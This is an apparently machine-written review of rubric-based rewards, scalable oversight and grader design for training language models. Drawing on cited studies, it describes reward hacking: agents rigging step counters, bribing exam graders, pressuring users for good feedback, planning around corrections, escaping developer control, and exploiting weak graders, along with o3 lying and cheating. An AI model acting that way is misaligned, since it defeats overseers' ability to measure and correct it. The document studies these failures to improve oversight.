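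Now suppose the model invents a kind of calculation no physicist has seen, with a fourth source of uncertainty nobody has named. The physicists can't rank such papers reliably or put the fourth source in a rubric. If the paper's central formula has a formal proof, a proof checker can still confirm the formula, provided somebody has stated it correctly. A person or a model judge would have to decide whether we learn anything important about physics from the formula.

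### Where human judgment of research runs out

Leike began his talk with a graph of AI progress against task difficulty. As AI systems improve, they can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. He expected training on human feedback to start failing once AI systems could do tasks too hard for people to reliably evaluate.

Leike's remedy was to give the evaluator AI assistance, as in recursive reward modeling. If a model points to a line of code and an input that breaks it, a person can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it. Leike extended the 2018 assumption that evaluating is easier than producing to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. He argued that if the assumption failed there, researchers could never persuade one another of a good idea, and everyone would have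 to come up with it independently. He admitted that an AI system could still write proposals that look good but have a flaw people would struggle to find, and that he didn't know how to tell which tasks people could safely judge with help.

Leike wanted machines to do all the cognitive work of evaluation so that people could focus on expressing their preferences, which he called very hard for a complex task. Writing a specification is one way to express preferences, so under his plan people would still do the part that the skeptic says is difficult.

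In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, although his team's scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. He compared training models whose actions people no longer understand to raising a score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust.

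In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. "Number go up" work has a clear measure to improve, such as how well a model predicts text. In normal science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was worthwhile and what its results mean, but they can test predictions and check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science and a weak record of evaluating conceptual research. He counts the 2018 papers on amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling as conceptual.

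Carlsmith thinks the answer depends on the type of research. He is optimistic about automating alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods, and hopes AI systems doing this work could help find better ways of evaluating the rest. He doubts that splitting an evaluation into small pieces always helps. A huge team of untrained online workers probably couldn't assess a new result in string theory, even with the task split up this way and AI systems debating the relevant points, and string theorists might likewise be unable to assess superhuman string theory. But his immediate goal is AI research at the level of top human experts, which he thinks is substantially easier to evaluate.

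Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. If researchers understood how a model generalizes from work they can check to work they can't, they could trust some outputs without reliably evaluating each one. Both arguments about specifications leave out this option because they are about grading outputs.

Bowkis and colleagues see a harder problem in alignment research. They define hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks as tasks "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". A summary of their paper gives the example of measuring the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI system, which nobody can do directly. A rubric written by people with flawed judgment could contain the same flaws.

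Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, sees a milder version of the problem in current systems. He writes that their outputs are improving faster in how good they seem than in how good they are, especially where the work is hard to check. He also thinks that safety researchers have neglected, or at least used to neglect, making AI systems better at conceptual work that is very hard to check. One reader replied in the forum discussion that much of this work is hard to check only when it is first produced. For example, nobody can grade a strategy memo on the day it is written, but six months later people can check whether its predictions came true.

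### Rewards grounded in the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) base their approach to training agents on consequences of this kind. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert scores an action without seeing what it leads to, because an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its human raters fail to appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards that come from the environment, such as exam results for a language tutor or measured tensile strength for an agent that designs materials. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by saying whether a cake was tasty after eating it, rather than judging the recipe.

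By this standard, most rubrics are still prejudgement, because a model judge scores the answer before anybody acts on it. Proof checking meets the standard better. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system.

Somebody still has to choose the grounded signal. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to select and combine signals to suit the user's goal. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward could depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then adjust the network over time, so a small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of learning from the environment. Silver and Sutton think people could correct a bad reward as its effects appear, much as people revise the goals they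 set for one another, but they say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) replies that an agent could game all of these signals. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. Letting user feedback choose among a hundred signals doesn't help if every combination rewards dangerous behavior. The agent could also pressure the user into giving good feedback. Byrnes also doesn't accept that people can keep correcting the reward, because a sufficiently capable agent would foresee the correction and plan around it.

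He adds that even a perfect specification might not be enough, because an agent learns its own estimate of which plans will be rewarded, and that estimate can be wrong in new situations. If a wrong estimate leads the agent to copy itself out of its developers' control, correcting the estimate afterwards comes too late.

Byrnes writes about future agents whose behavior comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. In the comments on his post, he expected developers to fix the lying and cheating of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 language model, by ordinary trial and error. He also thinks there is probably a reward function that would produce a capable and compassionate agent, although nobody has found one.

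Some consequences are also too dangerous to wait for. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin (2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. The most direct way to grade a strategy memo is to follow it, which may cost a company some money, but the most direct test of whether an AI system would seize power is to give it the opportunity, which is far more dangerous.

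## How much of a rubric reward is still learned from preferences

Training with a rubric doesn't require a reward model trained on preferences, but people's choices between answers can still affect the reward. Those choices can influence the judge's training, the criteria, the weights, and the benchmarks researchers use to test whether a rubric works.

The judge is usually a general-purpose chat model. Developers train almost all such models partly on human feedback (*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, 2025), so the judge has usually learned something about what people prefer before it reads a rubric.

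In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often models acting as judges picked the answer that a benchmark labels as better. Over four benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 81.8% without a rubric and 84.6% with one, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 86.3% to 88.9%. The rubric added fewer than three points in each case, so most of the agreement with the labels came from the judge.

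Weights tend to come from a model too. In the checklist experiments, the model that wrote each item also rated its importance from 0 to 100. Human choices affected these ratings only through the model's training, if at all.

Benchmarks such as RewardBench measure how often a grader picks the answer labeled as better. Some labels record correctness, as in JudgeBench, where one answer is factually or logically wrong, while others record the labelers' preferences. Higher accuracy on preference labels means that the rubric reproduces more of the labelers' choices, so a criterion that exposed a real flaw they had missed would lower the score.

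### Criteria chosen to reproduce preferences

Some methods train the rubric on preferences. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes criteria for a prompt and another uses them to choose between two answers. Training aims to make that choice match the label in a preference dataset. A preference reward model is trained toward almost the same goal, but it doesn't write criteria first. People can read the criteria, but training favors a criterion only because it leads to the labeled choice. If the labelers liked long answers, a criterion that favors long answers would do well.

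*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses a filter instead of training to produce rubrics for image generation and editing. For each labeled pair of images, a vision-language model (one that interprets images as well as text) writes five candidate rubrics explaining why the chosen image is better. In a separate step, a judge compares the pair again using each rubric. The filter keeps rubrics that lead to the labeled choice. The model revises the others and drops any that still fail after a fixed number of attempts. A model then merges the remaining rubrics into one, which the judge applies to new images.

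The paper describes this check as a weak safeguard against a model reinforcing its own errors. The check can't catch errors in the labels. If someone clicked on the wrong image, a rubric that correctly favors the other image fails the check.

On HPDv3, a large set of human choices between images, the filtered rubric raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 76.6% to 78.3%. HPSv3, the best of the trained reward models, scored 76.9%. A smaller judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, reached only 70.2% with its rubric. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* argues that judges already know a lot about human preferences but lack a structured way to apply that knowledge. If so, the rubric helps the judge apply preferences it has already learned, and a judge that had learned less would gain less from it.

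#### Helpful and misleading rubrics in C2

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, train both a rubric writer and a verifier from binary preferences, which are labels that record only which of two answers is better. They first checked whether rubrics that a model writes for itself help. These rubrics made little difference on average, but some helped a lot and others hurt a lot. GPT-5 rated several rubrics for each of 300 difficult pairs. Qwen3-8B chose correctly 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a highly rated one and 49.3% with a poorly rated one. Some of this gap comes from the rating method, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one.

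C2 then generates its own training data:

1. The base model writes 16 rubrics for a pair of answers.
2. The same model judges the pair without a rubric, then with each rubric, and the method records the probability it gives to the preferred answer.
3. A rubric counts as helpful if it raises that probability and leaves it above 50%. It counts as misleading if it lowers the probability and leaves it below 50%.
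4. The method keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair, and skips pairs that lack either kind.

Suppose the model gives the preferred answer a 60% chance without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the model still makes the right choice.

The rubric writer trains on these pairs of rubrics with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the chosen text and less likely to write the rejected text. The verifier learns through GRPO to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before it picks an answer. In use, it judges without any rubric it has labeled misleading.

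With Qwen3-8B, C2 averaged 78.5% over four benchmarks, while a verifier trained on the same preferences without rubrics averaged 74.7%. C2 uses about two and a half times as much computation per judgment, but it still led by about two points on RewardBench when the other verifier used the same amount of computation to take a majority vote. Leaving the misleading examples out of training lowered Qwen3-8B's average over three benchmarks by 2.8 points, more than removing either of the other components.

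C2 judges rubrics only by the preference label. If the labelers preferred a flattering answer, C2 would count a rubric that rewards flattery as helpful. Its 5,000 training pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which, as Xie and colleagues explain, GPT-4 rather than people scored the answers. The rubrics were therefore fitted to one model's preferences, which may only partly resemble human ones.

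Comparing answers can also improve a rubric without fitting it to labels. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of answers during training and adds criteria for errors or good qualities that the rubric missed. This method gained up to 8 percentage points over training on human-written rubrics alone.

### Rubrics against trained reward models

Xie and colleagues developed the text version of the filter in *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, and needed 70 preference pairs to build a rubric. With it, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues report that their method used about 370,000 times less data. But that figure leaves out any preference data used to make Qwen3-8B, which already scored 74.4% without a rubric.

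Labels from GPT-4 worked about as well as labels from people. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.6% with rubrics that Xie and colleagues derived from human choices, and 84.4% with rubrics derived from GPT-4's scores. However, another Skywork reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 90.9% on the same four benchmarks, two points above the best judge with a rubric.

The *Open Rubric System* makes a stronger case against scalar reward models, which output only a number. It starts with a meta-rubric, a written guide to which criteria to use and how to weight them. Given two answers, the judge lists how they differ, writes criteria about those differences, and compares the answers on each criterion from −2 (the first is much worse) to 2 (the first is much better). The overall preference is

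preference = (sum of weight × verdict) ÷ (sum of weights)

If the first answer is slightly better on a criterion with weight 5 and much worse on one with weight 3, the result is (5 − 6)/8, or about −0.13, so the first answer narrowly loses.

The system averaged 89.4 on four benchmarks, against 84.3 for the best scalar model, but its judge had 235 billion parameters and the scalar model had 8 billion. The gap was still about five points when both used Qwen3-8B (82.6 against 77.6). Part of the advantage may come from extra computation, since the judge writes out its criteria and considers each pair in both orders.

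Preferences still shaped the meta-rubric. Experts wrote the first version, then an automatic search added, deleted and changed criteria, keeping the versions that agreed most often with human choices on about 2,000 pairs, none of them from the four benchmarks. With the tuned version, the system scored 90.7 on RewardBench 2 and 82.3 on the Chinese part of PPE Preference, a benchmark of preferences between model outputs. With the experts' version, it scored 85.4 and 74.6. The best scalar model scored 84.1 and 79.6, so without the tuning the system would have led slightly on RewardBench 2 and trailed on the other benchmark.

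The comparison also leaves out the stronger Skywork model that Xie and colleagues tested. On the three benchmarks that both papers report, the *Open Rubric System* averages 91.8, the Skywork model it was compared with averages 85.6, and the stronger one averages 88.6. Its lead over the stronger model is about three points, compared with about six over the other.

Training with the system as the source of reward gave an average score of 71.3 over five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for an otherwise identical run with a scalar model. Nearly three quarters of the total gain came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, and the score on EQ-Bench fell by a point.

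### Checklists written without preference labels

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* is a cleaner test because nobody fitted its criteria to preference labels. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. Small models answered each instruction with varying success, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then turned the possible ways to fail into weighted yes-or-no questions. For the request "make a sentence with 'dense'", one question is whether the text contains the word, and another is whether the sentence is coherent and grammatical.

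The same 72-billion-parameter model scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores. Where a program could check the item exactly, they averaged the program's result with the model's score. They also had to add a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and suit its context. Without it, models sometimes learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

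Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two answers to each instruction, and the weighted scores determined which was better. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on any single checklist item and trained the model on them with DPO. The training data were still preferences between two answers, but the preferences came from a checklist and a judge. For comparison, the researchers also chose between answers using two preference reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and using the 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

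| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge without checklist | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict, whole prompt | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench, overall | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

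The paper's title fits the results on the first three benchmarks, which test whether a model follows detailed instructions. On the last two, which use more general requests, the Skywork reward model worked better than the checklist. This may be because a list of what the user asked for leaves out much of what makes people like an answer, while a preference model captures some of it.

The two columns for the judge show what the checklist contributes, because the same trained model made the choices in both. The checklist improved the result on all five benchmarks. Without a checklist, the judge gave full marks both to a correct Spanish translation and to a string of garbled text in several languages. So a rubric can add to the preferences its judge has already learned, at least when the instruction spells out what the user wants.

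The reward models predicted labeled choices on RewardBench much better than the checklist method did. In the safety category, for example, Skywork matched 93.0% of labels and the checklist method 71.4%. Yet training with Skywork made the model worse on IFEval and FollowBench. A grader that predicts preferences well can therefore still be a poor source of reward, which weakens arguments for rubrics based on benchmark accuracy, including most of the evidence for C2 and the *Open Rubric System*.

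Xie and colleagues later trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on choices made with their preference-derived rubric. It scored 57.0 on Arena-Hard and 42.2 on AlpacaEval after the same adjustments, beating both Skywork and the checklists. They took the other methods' scores from the checklist paper instead of rerunning those methods, so differences in setup may explain some of the gap. But the results fit the idea that, for general requests, preferences supply criteria that the instruction alone doesn't.

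### Expert judgment in a rubric and in a trained grader

An instruction to write a story or research proposal gives very little information about what makes one answer better than another. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how much of an expert's judgment on such tasks a written rubric can capture. They studied cases where an expert can judge the work but has time to review only a small share of it.

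A strong model played the expert. In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued each story and scored it from 0 to 100. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for alignment research and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. A weaker grader, built from the same model as the writer, supplied the reward during training. Ye and Benton trained the writer against this grader, collected new critiques from the expert, updated the grader and continued training. In the rubric experiments, they updated the grader when the expert's scores began to fall.

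To find the best achievable result, Ye and Benton also trained each writer directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They report what share of this gain each method that needed fewer expert scores achieved.

| Grader | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
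| Weak model with a written rubric, revised during training | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Weak model fine-tuned on the expert's critiques and scores | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The expert model wrote each rubric after reading ten pieces of work, its own critiques of them and the weak grader's attempts. Ye and Benton generated several rubrics at a time and combined the three that agreed most with the expert. For stories, the first rubric helped a lot, but later revisions added little. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the expert's original instructions. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit grading guidance.

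Again, the grader's agreement with the expert didn't reliably show whether training against it would improve the stories. In later rounds, the rubric-based grader sometimes still agreed somewhat with the expert, even though training against it made the stories worse.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The grader learned to reproduce the expert's full assessments, including the reasoning, and kept learning from new ones as the writer changed. In the story setting, Ye and Benton found that a grader trained only on the critiques, without scores, did just as well. When they trained a grader on the scores alone, the writer began to exploit it within 200 training steps, even after each update.

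At least some taste in stories or research can be put into words, since a grader could learn from the written critiques without seeing a score. But the expert's judgment could not be condensed into general instructions that a weak model could apply. Similarly, an editor may be able to explain what is wrong with each of a thousand stories and still be unable to write a page of rules that would let a novice find the same faults.

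The experiment doesn't show why the rubrics didn't close the gap. Each rubric drew on ten examples, while the fine-tuned graders learned from thousands, so the rubrics may have lacked information. Or the rubrics may have been good but Qwen3-8B too weak to apply them. The best version of a prompt with worked examples instead of a rubric also recovered about 35% of the gap for stories and none of it for research plans.

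None of the graders learned from choices between two outputs, so these results don't support preference reward models. The grader that learned only from scores is the closest to one, and it did badly. The successful graders better fit the 2018 plan for recursive reward modeling, in which a reward model could learn from various kinds of user feedback. Written critiques are one such kind, and they carry more information than comparisons. In this experiment, most of the expert's judgment ended up in the grader's weights, where nobody can read or edit it as they can a rubric.

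A simulated expert may also be easier to imitate than a real one. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 come from the same developer, and human experts disagree with one another in ways that a single model doesn't. Ye and Benton studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. On both, the expert was stronger than the writer and could assess anything the writer produced. On a superhuman task, the expert's critiques could be wrong, and a grader that learned to reproduce them perfectly would reproduce the mistakes too.

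## Who writes the criteria and what they leave out

Whether a rubric catches a serious fault can depend on a single line, so it matters a lot who writes that line and what they know at the time. Researchers can't yet test this on superhuman tasks, but they can test it on tasks that people understand, by comparing criteria from experts, models and published work.

### Where criteria come from

Experts are the most expensive source. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote the criteria, and professionals in law and finance wrote the rubrics for PRBench, another benchmark from 2025. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* that relying on experts is hard to scale because every new prompt needs more of their time.

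Experts can write some criteria for a task nobody has done. Engineers in the 1930s could say how much traffic a suspension bridge had to carry. They were much less likely to require that the deck not twist apart in a moderate wind, which is how the Tacoma Narrows Bridge failed in 1940.

A model can write a rubric from a reference answer, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, but somebody has to supply a good answer first. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel and colleagues (2025) took such answers from published research. A language model extracted a research goal from each paper, along with criteria for judging a plan to reach it. Qwen3-30B-A3B then learned to write research plans while a frozen copy of its original version graded them against the criteria. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the extracted criteria.

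That approval rate means most of the criteria made sense, but we can learn little from it about what they left out. A paper records one route to a goal, so a better plan that takes another route could fail criteria drawn from that paper. Papers also report problems that somebody has already made progress on, so training on those problems helps with others only if the model carries over what it learned.

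Chen and colleagues sort rubrics by whether their criteria are based on the requirements of the task, the observed behavior of models, or outside knowledge such as statutes and professional standards. A new task still has requirements, and existing standards may cover parts of it. People can observe model behavior as soon as a model attempts the task, but they have to recognize a fault before they can write a criterion against it.

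| Source of the criteria | What the writer needs | On a task no expert has done |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Time for each prompt or kind of task | They can state known requirements but may miss new kinds of failure |
| A model with a reference answer | A good answer | There is no such answer to start from |
| Published research | A paper on the problem | Only related problems have papers |
| A model with the prompt alone | An understanding of what the prompt leaves unsaid | Always possible, but nobody may notice what the model missed |

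### Model-written rubrics on difficult pairs

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested how well models write rubrics from the prompt alone. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a label for the better one and a human-written rubric of two to ten yes-or-no criteria. A model judge picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric. These are the percentages of correct choices for five of the seven judges:

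| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

The gap between the last two columns is 22 to 28 points for all seven judges. The same model applies the criteria in both columns, so most of the problem must be in the criteria the models wrote.

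In one prompt, the user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% to one that asked for the rate. In another prompt, the user requests code that converts every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric rewards an answer for admitting this. The model-written rubric requires particular software libraries that the user never mentioned.

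The gap was widest on safety. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 91.3% of the safety pairs with human rubrics but on only 25.3% with its own, far below the 50% expected by chance. In one case, the request was for explicit content about a real person, and the model wrote a rubric that checked for the requested details and had no criterion for refusing.

Writing more criteria didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when it sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two criteria picked at random from each human rubric.

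Zhang and colleagues also asked two people to judge 100 of the pairs. They chose correctly 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with rubrics that Gemini had written. Gemini's accuracy on the same pairs fell from 83% with the human rubrics to 54% with its own. So a capable judge, human or machine, can't make up for a bad rubric while following it. The study didn't test people without a rubric, so we can't tell whether Gemini's rubrics made their judgments worse than having no rubric.

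#### Whether the benchmark favors human rubrics

The pairs are an unusual selection from existing preference datasets. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair if the instruction was complex, if the reasoning contained errors that the final answer could hide, or if the worse answer looked better. An answer could look better by being at least one and a half times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident. This selection helps explain why two judges without rubrics did worse than chance. It also means the gap could be much smaller on everyday prompts.

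The human-written rubrics got more review than the generated ones. Both the annotators and the models saw only the instruction, not the answers. But for the human rubrics, two annotators worked independently and a senior reviewer merged their versions. The team then spot-checked the safety and reasoning rubrics against other model answers to make sure the criteria separated good answers from bad ones. The generated rubrics had no second writer, reviewer or spot-check.

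People also supplied the rubrics and the labels. If annotators and labelers agree that a model should ask for a missing interest rate, the human rubric will lead to the labeled answer, even though some users would rather have a figure with the assumption stated. Shared views about what makes an answer good could explain part of the 27-point gap. Spot checks on some rubrics probably can't explain a gap that large.

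A stricter comparison of the criteria themselves has a similar problem. The best of five generation methods, which started from general criteria that people had written, reproduced 53.8% of the human criteria. For every method, more than half of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinations", but the term would also cover sensible criteria that the annotators didn't think of.

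### What happens when an answer satisfies a generated rubric

Training with a rubric as the reward pushes answers to meet more of its criteria. The rubric is therefore useful if meeting those criteria makes answers better, whether or not it resembles an expert's rubric.

Skalnes and colleagues tested this on 105 HealthBench prompts, with rubrics written by Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5. They first applied four existing measures, which compare the criteria directly or use the scores that rubrics give to a fixed set of answers. All three models did moderately well, with few statistically significant differences between them. But the results depended heavily on the details. The overlap between generated and expert criteria was around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but fell as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to imply the other.

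In the new test, GPT-5.6 Terra answered each prompt and then edited its answer as little as possible to meet every generated criterion. A judge scored both versions against the physicians' rubric. The measure is

transfer = (expert criteria newly met − expert criteria newly failed) ÷ expert criteria failed before the edit

If an answer fails four expert criteria, and the edited version meets two of those but fails one that the original met, the transfer is (2 − 1)/4, or 25%. The transfer was 11% with Claude Opus 5's rubrics and not clearly above zero with the other two models' rubrics. The results were similar when GPT-5.6 Terra fixed one failed criterion at a time, with 82% to 87% of these fixes leading to no improvement on the expert rubric.

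When GPT-5.6 Terra instead edited its answers to fail every generated criterion, the answers no longer met 55–70% of the expert criteria they had met before. Skalnes and colleagues conclude that, on this task, generated rubrics are mainly useful for detecting that answers have become worse. But these edits shortened the answers to 42% of their original length on average, and an answer that has lost more than half its text would fail many criteria in almost any rubric. The difference between editing answers to meet the generated criteria and editing them to fail also didn't hold for answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

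The small gains seem to conflict with the large HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*, but the models' different starting points may explain this. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, which probably had many obvious faults to fix. GPT-5.6 Terra already met many of the criteria that both a model and a physician would think of. The generated criteria it failed had weaker matches in the expert rubric than those it met. If this explanation is right, model-written rubrics help a weak model catch up but become less useful as it improves, which is discouraging for superhuman tasks.

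The expert standard also has problems. Skalnes and colleagues compared the physicians' answers in HealthBench with deliberately poor answers from a model told to satisfy the rubric for an unrelated prompt. The physicians' answers scored higher on the expert rubrics only about 60% of the time. Skalnes and colleagues therefore doubt that the physicians' answers are a gold standard. The rubrics might also miss some of what made those answers good, and we can't tell from this figure alone which explanation is right.

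### Rubrics written under expert guidance

The generators in both studies worked without research or expert help on each prompt. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) put far more work into each rubric in *FinAutoRubric*. Finance experts write reusable guidance on what counts as evidence, how to do calculations and how to assign points. For each question, GPT-5.6 Sol researches the expected values online or computes them with code. Claude Opus 5 then reopens the sources and works out the values again. If the rubric still fails the system's checks, a person steps in.

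Lee and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare how generated and expert rubrics ranked eight answers to each question. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. On three finance benchmarks, rubrics from FinAutoRubric scored 0.51 to 0.68, while those from five simpler generators scored 0.35 to 0.62. FinAutoRubric's lead was clearest on BigFinanceBench. On FrontierFinance, one of the simpler generators scored slightly higher, though the difference was within noise.

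Most rubric generators could produce criteria on the right topics. On BigFinanceBench, a generator called Qworld covered 92% of the expert criteria when the expected values didn't have to match, but 24% when they did. Its rankings agreed least with the experts'. FinAutoRubric covered 78% and 61%. A criterion such as "states the company's debt ratio" gives no expected value, so a grader can't use it to tell a correct figure from a plausible wrong one.

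Three in-house analysts also compared expert and generated rubrics for 45 questions without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated rubric in 107 of 135 judgments and the expert one in 21. Three of the expert rubrics contained errors, including one that said revenue had declined in two of Intel's divisions in 2024, when it had grown. But the analysts disagreed about partial credit. One objected to giving half the points to an answer that stopped halfway, while another wanted credit for every step, so that a single mistake wouldn't erase credit for the correct steps.

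Generated rubrics did much better here than in *RubricBench*, plausibly because the rubric writer had expert guidance, research tools and a reviewer. Without the reviews, coverage of the expert criteria and their values fell from 61% to 42%. The subject may also have helped, since many finance questions ask for figures that a reviewer can look up or recalculate, whereas noticing that a user's request is impossible takes a different kind of judgment. Lee and colleagues did not test whether their rubrics work as a training reward.

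Lee and colleagues argue that a weaker writer can evaluate a stronger model, a claim that bears directly on superhuman tasks. They say the guidance and evidence hold the writer to a standard above its own ability. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than GPT-5.6 Sol, earned 77.3% of the points on their benchmark of 100 questions. That score doesn't establish their claim, because GPT-6 Astra could have lost points through its own mistakes or mistakes in the rubrics. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no expert verified which answers were correct.

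### Why a rubric goes stale

A rubric covers the strengths and faults its writer expected, but training changes the model. Eventually, every answer to a prompt may meet the same criteria and get the same score, so the model learns nothing more from that prompt. The model may also develop faults that no criterion mentions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a mathematical reason to worry most about errors among the best answers. When training maximizes a reward r and penalizes drift from the starting model, the ideal result is

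new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.2. An answer with reward 0.95 then gains about 90 times as much weight as one with reward 0.05. The top tenth of answers ends up with about 40% of the total probability, and the bottom tenth with less than half a percent.

If a rubric ranks the worse half of answers correctly but reverses the order of the better half, the model concentrates on answers of middling quality as β falls, because those get the highest scores. If the rubric reverses only the worse half, the model still ends up with the best answers. The analysis assumes that equally good answers always get the same score. Real rubrics don't guarantee this, so a model could also exploit errors that the analysis leaves out.

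*Chasing the Tail* builds criteria from the best available answers. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric, which a model judge uses to score a pool of answers. GPT-4.1 then looks for what distinguishes the top two and turns the difference into a new or sharper criterion. The process repeats with the revised rubric. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

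Training on the improved rubrics worked better. After training with the initial rubrics for medical prompts, Qwen3-8B-Base beat Qwen3-8B in 21.7% of comparisons. With rubrics refined on four pairs of strong and varied answers, it won 34.4%. Its HealthBench score was 0.351 with the refined rubrics, compared with 0.300 with the initial ones. The HealthBench result is better evidence because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the direct comparisons.

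The rubrics remained weak on pairs of high-quality answers, where accuracy matters most according to the theory. On these pairs, their scores matched GPT-4.1's choice 40.3% of the time before this refinement and 47.9% after it, with ties counted as errors. On pairs of weaker answers, agreement rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. Further training with the refined rubrics still eventually made the model worse, but later than with the original ones.

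The strong answers came from models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was far more capable than the model in training. A developer training the most capable model has no stronger model to provide such answers, although *Chasing the Tail* suggests that longer reasoning or rewriting could also produce better ones. Someone would still have to recognize which difference between two excellent answers matters.

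Other methods revise the rubric using answers from the model being trained. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* derives new criteria by comparing the current model's answers with those of a reference model. DR Tulu, a 2025 recipe for training models that search the web and write long reports, also updates its rubrics during training. A language model compares several reports on the same question and writes criteria for new strengths and faults. The method drops criteria that every report meets, since they no longer affect which report scores best.

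Both methods can catch faults that nobody predicted, if the model comparing the answers detects them. But comparison is unlikely to reveal a fault that all the answers share. For example, DR Tulu would have no contrast to draw on if a model's reports all left out the same kind of evidence.

### Conflicts between written principles

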